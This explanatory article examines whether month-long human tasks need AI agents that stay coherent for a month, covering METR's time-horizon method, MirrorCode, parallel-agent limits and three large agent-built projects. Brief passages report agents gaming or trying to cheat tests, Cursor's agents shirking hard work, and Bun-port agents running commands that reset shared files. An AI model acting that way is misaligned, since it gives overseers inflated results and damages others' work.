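# Do month-long human tasks need AI agents that stay coherent for a month?

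## What "a month-long task" measures

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files, look at the results and choose what to do next. Researchers often rate agents by their *time horizon*, the length of the tasks they predict an agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, proposed the measure in March 2025 and publishes the best-known figures. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

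Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon is how long a skilled programmer would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR does not report how long the model itself spends on those tasks. A one-month horizon would likewise refer to tasks that take a person a month, not necessarily to a month of unbroken, coherent work by one agent.

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, makes this mistake when it introduces METR as a group that tests how long AI systems can handle hard tasks autonomously. A paragraph later, it correctly describes the latest result as tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpret METR's chart because its measures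 are complex.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries its current figures, says that a horizon expresses how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the first horizon paper, described the horizon of AI agents as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate".

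### How METR arrives at the figure

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They began by timing people, as METR still does. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In the original study they also earned extra pay for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours.

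A task's length, or *human time*, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the human time is 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 5. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The contractors start each task without prior context, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. It expects someone who already knew the project to be quicker.

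Then the agents try. One agent's work on a task from start to stop is a *run*, and METR launches six independent runs for each task. It fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve for probabilities) to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task of human time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon lies where the same curve crosses 0.8, at h divided by 4^(1/k). With k equal to 1, that is a quarter of the 50% figure. The gap is about that large in practice. For Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the 16-hour result, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

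The "half the time" figure is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the range around its horizon, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This calculation does not include the agent's own working time. As an extreme example, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model when it has to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Although the model answers almost immediately, its estimated 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. These tasks are not METR's, so the estimate does not belong on METR's chart.

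### Five lengths of one project

Kwa equates a month with 167 working hours, a little over four weeks at forty hours a week. Suppose a small company wants a new invoicing program with a database, tax rules for several countries, screens for the staff, and a tool that imports ten years of old records, and that one experienced engineer, new to the company, could build it in 167 hours. Those 167 hours are the project's *solo time*, the only measure of its length used to calculate a time horizon.

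*Team time* is the calendar time that a large team would take. Twenty engineers would perhaps need a week or two, rather than 167/20 hours (a little over one working day), because somebody has to settle the design of the database before anybody can finish the import tool, and twenty people need time to agree. If the company had instead ordered 167 unrelated one-hour repairs, the solo time would be the same, but twenty engineers could finish in little more than a day.

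According to METR, an agent's clock time is typically several times shorter than a person's on tasks the agent completes successfully, largely because agents take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. At five times the engineer's speed, an agent would need about 33 hours for the invoicing program. METR does not publish exact times because they vary so much with the setup and the company that runs the model.

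Steps and tokens give a steadier count of what an agent does. A step is one action, such as running a test or changing a file. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write. Testers also use these units to limit agents. According to emptysqua.re, the models in the original study had no time limit, only a generous token limit. METR now sets limits on both.

The last length is the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A big software project can produce far more code, test output and error messages than fit in it. One remedy is *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary so the run can continue. An agent deep into the invoicing program may then know about a decision from the first hour only from a line in the summary. If the summary leaves the decision out, the agent has to find it again in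 the files or work without it.

The software around the model, its *harness*, usually manages this. It gives the model tools, memory, retries and sometimes other agents to direct. METR calls the harness a "scaffold" and chooses one for each model after testing the model on a small set of practice tasks. A horizon therefore measures a model and its harness together.

"A month of coherent work" can mean either agent coherence or project coherence. *Agent coherence* means that one agent's actions stay consistent with a single goal and plan throughout its run. *Project coherence* means that the parts of a project fit together, regardless of who made them or how many runs it took. For example, the first decision on the invoicing program might be to store every amount in whole cents. An agent that still does so at the end of a long run shows agent coherence, at least on this point. But the tax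 rules and the import tool can both use whole cents even if two agents wrote them a week apart without seeing each other's work, provided both agents read the same design document. The company that ordered the program needs the parts to fit together, and we can't infer from the 167 hours how much agent coherence that requires.

The mistaken reading has some basis. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, explained that task length seemed a useful measure because agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. Length was therefore supposed to capture coherence. Each agent in METR's tests also has to complete its task in one run, so success on a task that takes a programmer 12 hours is evidence that the agent kept to its purpose throughout,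 although the run lasted only three hours if the agent worked four times as fast as the programmer.

### Why a thousand short problems do not make a long task

For METR, a month-long task has to be a coherent unit of work that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces", so short tasks that merely add up to a month don't count. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching ten million words for a few specific facts isn't a long task either, since many people, or many parallel calls to a model, could each search a part. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

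This rule makes a long task hard in a way that a collection of short tasks is not. Without it, a one-month horizon would be evidence only that an agent can do one-hour tasks and keep doing them for a long time.

Yet timing a person cannot show whether a task obeys the rule, because someone working alone does everything in sequence. The invoicing program and the 167 unrelated repairs both take 167 hours. Kwa's phrase "serial human labor" accurately describes how the person worked, but it doesn't tell us whether the work had to be done in that order. Only the judgement of the people who design the test keeps piles of short tasks out of it, and their standard depends on what "trivially" means.

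That judgement is fairly safe for a four-hour bug hunt, but it gets harder at 167 hours. On a software project of that length, one engineer can write the tax rules while another builds the screens, but the pieces can't be handed to strangers working separately, because everything depends on the same database. The project is partly splittable, as most projects of that size probably are. People already divide up such work. Kwa points out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration. Lee adds that tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks, and that their goals may change along the way. Two projects could each have a solo time of 167 hours and pass METR's rule, yet differ enormously in how much of the work has to happen in one unbroken sequence.

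### Where measured horizons stand

The length of the tasks AI models can complete has grown very fast. In Lee's summary of METR's estimates, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 12 hours.

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test contains few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that most of the longer tasks have no human timings at all, so a consistent error in guessing their length could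 distort the apparent speed of progress. METR is also running out of tasks that the best models fail, which it needs to place the point where success falls to 50%. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set.

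METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the headline figure secondhand, citing a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one human work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, Naam reports, but he worked it out from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities and did not time any tasks. If a work week is about right,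 the best agents can finish tasks roughly a quarter as long as the 167-hour month, so the length would have to double about twice more to reach a month.

These values depend on which tasks go into the test. When METR (2026) moved from its first set of tasks to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably followed a slightly different trend. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

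Figures from inside AI companies are far lower than the benchmark ones. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a few hours at most, compared with something like a week on METR's tasks. Naam puts the length at which they succeed 80% of the time at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustment for flawed tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. He concludes that the benchmark charts are wrong about the real world.

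One can accept the data without going quite that far. METR's tasks are well specified and a program can check the answers, but METR warns that most jobs are not like that. Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves its models.

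## How long agents take to do work that takes people weeks

An agent that can do a month of human work would probably need far less than a month, because METR finds that agents are "several times faster" than people on the tasks the agents complete.

Besides taking fewer actions, agents write code much faster than a person types, and the two effects multiply. An agent that takes half as many actions as a person and spends a fifth as long on each finishes in a tenth of the time.

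METR's comparison leaves out failed runs, which can last much longer than successful ones because a stuck agent may keep trying until its budget runs out.

Agents' run times vary widely on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks. The models Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both pass 43.4% of the tasks, but the leaderboard lists a run time of 61 hours for Kimi and 177 hours for Opus. Opus wrote about two and a half times as many tokens, which would explain most of the gap. GPT-6 Astra wrote fewer tokens than either but took longer than Kimi, at 80 hours.

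### A benchmark of weeks-long programs

METR's own tasks are mostly too short to show whether agents keep this speed over weeks of human work. The tasks in *MirrorCode* are much longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed this benchmark with METR, which also gave it a grant. Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results for METR in April, and Epoch AI launched the full benchmark in June.

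In each task, the agent gets a finished program, its documentation and some example tests. It can try any command in the program but cannot look inside it. The agent has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output as the original, including the error messages. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them so that the agent can't pass by building a table of the right answers instead of writing a working program. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. The agent has no internet access, and Epoch AI scores its code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat in a trial, none succeeded against the current version.

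In MirrorCode, one agent does all the work without human help. It uses a simple harness with a command line, a text editor, and a tool that checks its code against the visible tests. When a run outgrows the context window, compaction lets it continue. MirrorCode times are therefore the lengths of single runs.

MirrorCode gives agents larger budgets than many coding benchmarks, which cap spending at $1 to $10 per task even when a person would need weeks. In its original experiments, agents had no time limit and could use a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. Its public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but stops each attempt after seven days. The leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original experiments.

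At the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the benchmark's findings that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. That 68% is higher than any single model's solve rate because one perfect run by any model is enough. The agents had most trouble with ruff, a program that checks and formats Python code.

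The programs in all these tests are open source, so their original code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization and found that models rebuilt several that showed no signs and failed on others that did. It concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, but cannot rule out that it helped. Memorization may have affected speed more than success, since partly remembered code could save an agent hours on a program it could have rebuilt anyway.

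### Rebuilding gotree in 14 hours

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 working hours. Dividing by the agent's 14 hours gives a speed-up of roughly 6 to 49 times. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the human time, which is an estimate. If the true figure is 167 hours, one month by Kwa's definition, the agent worked about 12 times as fast as a person.

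The difference is larger in calendar time because an agent doesn't stop in the evening. Two weeks of an engineer's work span 336 hours and seventeen weeks span 2,856, so the agent was 24 to 204 times as fast. A manager waiting for the program would care about this comparison, but the first is better for judging how fast the agent itself works.

The agent's best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on one unusual case in a command for changing date annotations. Strictly speaking, the agent didn't solve the task, but Epoch AI calls these versions near-perfect, which seems fair. If the human estimate is about right, one agent has already done roughly a month of human work in a little over half a day.

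A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the launch, argues that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so the job splits into small pieces that suit language models. Epoch AI stresses that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the entire program. Both views are probably partly true of gotree. Many of its 40 commands look like separate small jobs, but they presumably all have to handle trees in the same way. The result is therefore good evidence of speed, but weaker evidence that an agent could manage a project whose parts depend heavily on each other.

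### The 19-day run

Epoch AI also reports that an agent worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. That is 456 hours, more than 30 times as long as the gotree run. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through.

Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months. If this one would take three months, or about 500 working hours, the agent took only slightly fewer hours than a person would. If it would take one month, the agent took almost three times as many hours. Either way, the agent would have finished in fewer calendar days, if it did finish.

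Epoch AI's web page and newsletter give the run's cost and length but don't name the model or the program, or say whether the new program passed its tests. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. If so, this run also failed, at least by the strict rule. Yet Clark quotes the researchers as writing that models "successfully reimplemented" large programs, including pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code.

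These accounts may use different thresholds. Eight of the 25 programs never had a perfect run, but four of those eight had a run above 99%. If all the large programs are among the eight, no model solved a large task under the strict rule, although some came as close as gotree did. It is also unclear what counts as "large". By Clark's figures, a program that only selects and reorders columns of data has 87,000 lines, more than pkl.

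Nobody can calculate a speed from the 19 days without knowing whether the work succeeded. The 19 days are also poor evidence of coherence, because an agent that has lost track of its plan can keep editing files and running tests for days.

The gotree run cost about $18 an hour, and the 19-day run cost less than $6 an hour. The 19-day run may have used a cheaper model or a slower service, or its agent may have spent more of its time waiting for programs to run, when a model produces no tokens and costs nothing.

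### What speed cannot shorten

A faster model saves nothing on time it spends waiting. Tests take as long to run for an agent as for a person, and so does an experiment that needs a night on a computer. A simple formula separates the two parts:

run time = thinking work / speed-up + waiting

Thinking work is the time a person would spend reading, deciding and writing. The speed-up is how many times faster the agent does that work. Waiting is the time when neither a person nor an agent can continue until something else finishes.

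Suppose that 40 of a project's 167 hours are spent waiting for tests and experiments, and the other 127 are spent thinking and writing. If an agent thinks and writes ten times as fast as a person, it finishes that part in 12.7 hours. The whole run takes 12.7 + 40 = 52.7 hours, so the agent is only about 3.2 times as fast overall. At 50 times human speed, the run would still take 42.5 hours. However fast the agent is, the run can't take less than 40 hours unless the waits are shortened, for instance by running several experiments at once.

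The earlier estimate of 33 hours for the invoicing program, at five times the engineer's speed, assumed no waiting. With 40 hours of waiting, the same agent would need 65.4 hours.

The 167 working hours exclude some waits. If an engineer starts a long experiment on Friday evening and reads the results on Monday morning, the weekend adds nothing to the hours she worked. An agent that starts the same experiment may have nothing else to do until it ends, so its run includes the whole weekend. The same happens when a customer takes a day to answer a question. On projects with many such waits, even a very fast agent could run for about as many hours as the person works, or longer.

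MirrorCode tasks probably involve little waiting for their size, since many of the programs are command-line tools that run quickly. Research that includes training models would involve much more waiting.

Work with machines doesn't always involve much waiting. Clark describes an Anthropic trial in which people, helped by Claude, needed 181 minutes in August 2025 to get a four-legged robot through a set of tasks. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 working alone did all but one of the tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The robot presumably moved at about the same pace both times. Unless the missing task took up most of the three hours, the people must have spent most of their time working out how to control the robot, which the model could do faster.

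A faster agent still has to do dependent steps in order. Suppose the invoicing program's import tool fails on the old records, and each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have seen before. Fixing twenty such faults takes twenty steps in sequence, whether a person does it in three days or an agent does it in three hours. The agent can't shorten the sequence by taking fewer actions, because it can't repair the second fault until the first repair has exposed it.

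For the same reason, a run that takes little time can still use a very large number of tokens. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a context window of one million tokens, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1*. On Snorkel AI's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 121,000 tokens per hour of listed run time. At that rate, an agent would write 1.7 million tokens in 14 hours, more than a window of that size holds. The files and test results it reads also take up space, often more than its own writing.

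An agent rebuilding something like gotree might therefore fill its context window several times in a single run and have to rely on summaries and files to recall its early decisions. This problem is hard to foresee from the 14 hours alone, because an agent ten times as fast as a person finishes ten times sooner but has about as many earlier decisions to keep consistent.

### How long people let agents work

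In everyday use, agents usually stop long before 14 hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The longest turns have grown. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the drop: a rush of new users may have changed the mix of turns, and people may have returned from the holidays with more narrowly defined tasks.

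METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time was nearly five hours. That is how long the tasks take people, whereas the 42 minutes is clock time for the agent, so the two figures don't show that people let agents do only a seventh of what they are capable of. An agent seven times as fast as a person would need about 43 minutes for a five-hour task, so the figures could even describe the same amount of work. We can't tell whether they do, because nobody timed people on the tasks in Anthropic's data.

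METR's agents work alone on self-contained tasks that have no consequences outside the test, whereas Claude Code often stops to consult the user. Its most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches, at 35% of the times it stops itself. Users interrupt mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections. After either kind of stop, work on the same project can continue in the next turn, so a short turn doesn't necessarily mean that the project was short or that the agent lost coherence.

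Turns can also get shorter while agents improve. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and an agent can shorten its turn by handing parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version, which would shorten a turn without making the task any easier.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. Its best evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust and changes to the product contributed. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These internal figures are harder to interpret, because people may have been giving the agent more freedom or the agent may have needed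 less help.

More recent figures from OpenAI are far larger, but they add up the work of many agents and don't measure how long any single agent worked. In June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of turns a day on Codex, its coding agent, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives 71 hours for the 99th percentile on 11 June and 2.5 hours for the median user. Running 71 hours of turns in one day requires an average of about three agents working around the clock.

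Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A model estimated those times, and the figure includes requests whether or not the agent succeeded. An agent working at ten times human speed would finish an eight-hour task that involves no waiting in 48 minutes, slightly longer than the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code.

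## Splitting a project among agents working at the same time

Several agents working at once can finish a project sooner than one, and each may need to stay coherent for only part of it. How much time they save depends on how many steps have to wait for other steps.

### The limits on finishing time

Let W be the total work in a project, in hours for one worker, and let p be the number of workers. Let S be the length of the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. If all the workers are equally fast, the finishing time T can't be less than W/p, because p workers do at most p hours of work in an hour. It can't be less than S either, because an extra worker can't start a step before the steps it depends on are complete. So

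T ≥ max(W/p, S)

There is also an upper limit, provided that nobody stands idle while a step is ready to start. Under that rule, if somebody is idle, then every step that could be under way already is, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. The periods with an idle worker therefore add up to S hours at most. No more than p − 1 workers are idle at any moment in those periods, so the team loses at most (p − 1)S hours of labour. Its total hours, pT, are then at most W + (p − 1)S, and dividing by p gives

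T ≤ S + (W − S)/p

The invoicing program takes 167 hours of work. Suppose its critical path is 40 hours long, because someone has to design the database, then write the import tool, then repair the faults that the old records expose one after another. Eight engineers would need at least 40 hours and at most 40 + 127/8, or about 56. Twenty engineers would need 40 to 46 hours. No number of engineers could finish more than about 4.2 times (167/40) as fast as one engineer.

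Adding workers can't shorten the critical path, but using faster ones can. Eight agents working at five times the engineers' speed would finish in 8 to 11 hours if no step involved waiting for something else.

The critical path also depends on how people organise the project. If the engineers agree on the database layout on the first morning, work on the tax rules and the screens can go ahead while somebody works out the details of the database.

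### What coordination adds

These limits leave out the time spent communicating. Brooks's law, named after the software engineer Frederick Brooks, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up their colleagues' time while they learn the project, and more people have to keep each other informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for 8 people and 2,016 for 64.

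Suppose that every pair of engineers on the invoicing program has to spend one hour settling details. Each engineer in a team of p then loses p − 1 hours, and a rough estimate of the finishing time is

S + (W − S)/p + (p − 1)

This is lowest with 11 engineers, at about 62 hours. With 20 engineers it is 65 hours, and with 64 it is 105.

Agents that share files and notes avoid part of this overhead. An agent can read a design document without interrupting anyone, so 64 agents need 64 readings instead of 2,016 conversations between pairs. They don't need colleagues to train them either, although each agent still has to read enough about the project to do useful work.

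If the pieces depend on each other, coordination work again grows with the number of pairs of agents. When each agent's changes affect all the others' work, each of 64 agents has to account for 63 sets of changes, whether it learns of them from a message or a file. Sharing files also makes agents wait, because two agents can't safely edit the same lines at once.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured how token use changes with team size. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight small web applications, including an online shop and a library system, using the same model and instructions throughout. Tokens per agent fell to a minimum at six to eight agents and then rose. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size.

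Eight is not necessarily the best team size, though. If a fixed amount of work divided perfectly, total tokens would stay level and tokens per agent would keep falling as the team grew. The rising total is therefore a sign of duplicated work and coordination even in small teams. Beyond the team size with the fewest tokens per agent, doubling the number of agents more than doubles total tokens. The token counts don't show whether the larger teams finished sooner or wrote better programs.

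Wu and colleagues also tried a team with a central coordinator and fewer direct links between the other agents. Its quality and token use were about as good as those of existing multi-agent systems, but it was slower. Cutting links may have put more steps on the critical path, since work that goes through a coordinator has to wait for it.

### Team time as a measure of difficulty

The time a team needs to finish a project depends mainly on the critical path and on coordination, and hardly at all on the total work. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra says her METR colleague Tom, evidently Tom Cunningham, suggested that the time a team needs for a task may be a better proxy for its "intrinsic difficulty" than the time one person needs.

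Short tasks can be measured by either solo time or team time, because the two are about the same. Ten programmers can't debug one failing test much faster than one can, because the right next step depends on everything that came before it. METR's tasks have ranged from one second to perhaps 20 hours, and Cotra thinks solo and team time have been very similar over that range. She expects them to diverge quickly beyond it, because she thinks longer work is usually easier to divide.

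This would change how fast horizons appear to grow. Suppose team time is what limits agents, and the longest team time they can manage doubles from 20 hours to 40. For a task that can't be divided, a team time of 20 hours means a solo time of 20 hours. If communication takes almost no time, the invoicing program has a team time of little more than 40 hours but a solo time of 167. Doubling the team time agents can manage would then raise the time horizon more than eightfold, because METR calculates the horizon from solo time. Cotra concluded early in 2026 that, if the conjecture is right, solo-time horizons should start to grow faster than exponentially at about that point.

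The proposal also distinguishes between projects that would take one person the same amount of time. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may be a "real" year-long task, unlike most large software projects. A big team might not prove the conjecture much sooner, so the project's team time would stay close to a year.

But team time would be much harder to measure. METR would have to pay whole teams to do the same project, and the result would depend on how large and well organised the teams were. Team time would also include meetings that agents may not need. And if a project's team time is short only because an experienced engineer divided the work well, a group of agents would have to be able to divide it well too.

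### Three large projects

In three projects from the first half of 2026, many agents worked on software that would take people months. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried to build a web browser. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents rewrote Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the agents himself.

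All three have an interest in the results. Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic, whose models they used, and Cursor sells coding agents.

| | C compiler (Carlini) | Web browser (Lin) | Bun in Rust (Sumner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds | About 64 at peak |
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens across the experiments; no dollar figure | About $165,000 |
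| Code | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 535,496 lines of Zig replaced; about 1 million lines added |
| Human part | One researcher built and revised the tests and the harness | Staff designed the agents' roles and refined the prompts | One engineer prepared the port, watched the agents and corrected their instructions |
| Quality | Can build Linux, with some help from another compiler; slow output | No measure of how well the browser works | Passed all existing tests; 19 known regressions, since fixed |

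Carlini's agents had no manager and exchanged no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared project, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. The agents' changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually reconcile them.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. At that point 16 agents were no better than one, because the remaining work had to be done one step at a time.

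Carlini got around this with GCC, the long-established compiler. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's share of the files, and if it broke, the agent could narrow the search. This let different agents find different bugs at the same time. The method shortened the critical path, but only because Carlini thought of it and already had a working compiler to compare with.

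The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini reports that it relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, that its assembler and linker are still buggy, and that its source code is well below the standard of an expert. Even with all its optimizations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimizations off.

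An outside test suggests that "less efficient" greatly understates the problem. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* used both compilers to build the database program SQLite from the same source code on identical virtual machines. According to the summary on the developer site daily.dev, the new compiler's version of SQLite gave correct results but ran 737 to 158,000 times slower than GCC's. This was mainly because the compiled code kept moving values out to memory instead of holding them in the processor's much faster registers. The compiler also produced the same output at every optimization setting. Carlini had asked for an optimizing compiler and had put one agent in charge of efficient output, so this part of the project largely failed.

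*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) is a more favourable review by the creator of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. A post of the same title by skybrian on the forum Tildes quotes Lattner's view that the project shows an AI system "maintaining coherence across an entire engineering system".

This project coherence required much less agent coherence, because the work was split across nearly 2,000 separate sessions. Even if all 16 agents had run day and night for two weeks, the average session would have lasted only 2.7 hours. Project coherence also had limits, since by the end new features and fixes often broke parts that had worked before.

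Cursor had more trouble with coordination. Its agents also began as equals, claiming tasks through a shared file with locks. Some held their locks too long or didn't release them, which slowed 20 agents to the output of two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

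Cursor got better results when it gave the agents different jobs. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed the tasks without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Planners could also appoint other planners for particular areas. Cursor added an agent to check and combine the work, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Lin reports that with this setup, hundreds of workers could add code to one project with few conflicts.

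Fortune (2026) asked whether such a system could keep going for days without drifting from its task and reported that the researchers' answer was "mostly yes". But Lin writes that the system still needs periodic fresh starts to counter drift, so the project kept going for a week without the individual agents staying coherent for that long. The quality of the browser is also hard to judge. feedbagel's *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* summarises a critic's complaint that Cursor implied success without evidence. The complaint seems fair, since a million lines of code doesn't show that the browser works well.

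Sumner's port is the strongest of the three results. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, he started agents on all 1,448. About two minutes later, they were interfering with each other by running commands that set aside or reset the shared files. He banned those commands and divided 64 agents among four copies of the project, because 64 copies would not have fitted on the disk.

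About 50 of these automated workflows ran over the 11 days. The agents worked in parallel within each stage, and more agents could have shortened some stages, but the stages largely had to run in order. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, after which none of the code worked. The agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before the program could start, and it had to start before they could run its tests. They spent most of the remaining time getting the tests to pass on six platforms.

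Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. Sixty-four agents running for 11 days would be almost 17,000 agent hours. The true number is lower, because 64 was the peak and the computer sometimes froze, but the agents may still have used more hours than the engineers would have. Many of those hours went to checking, because two agents reviewed the code each agent wrote and another applied the corrections. The port took about 3% of the estimated year mainly because so many agents worked at once and didn't stop at night.

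Sumner says the new version has held up well. It fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June.

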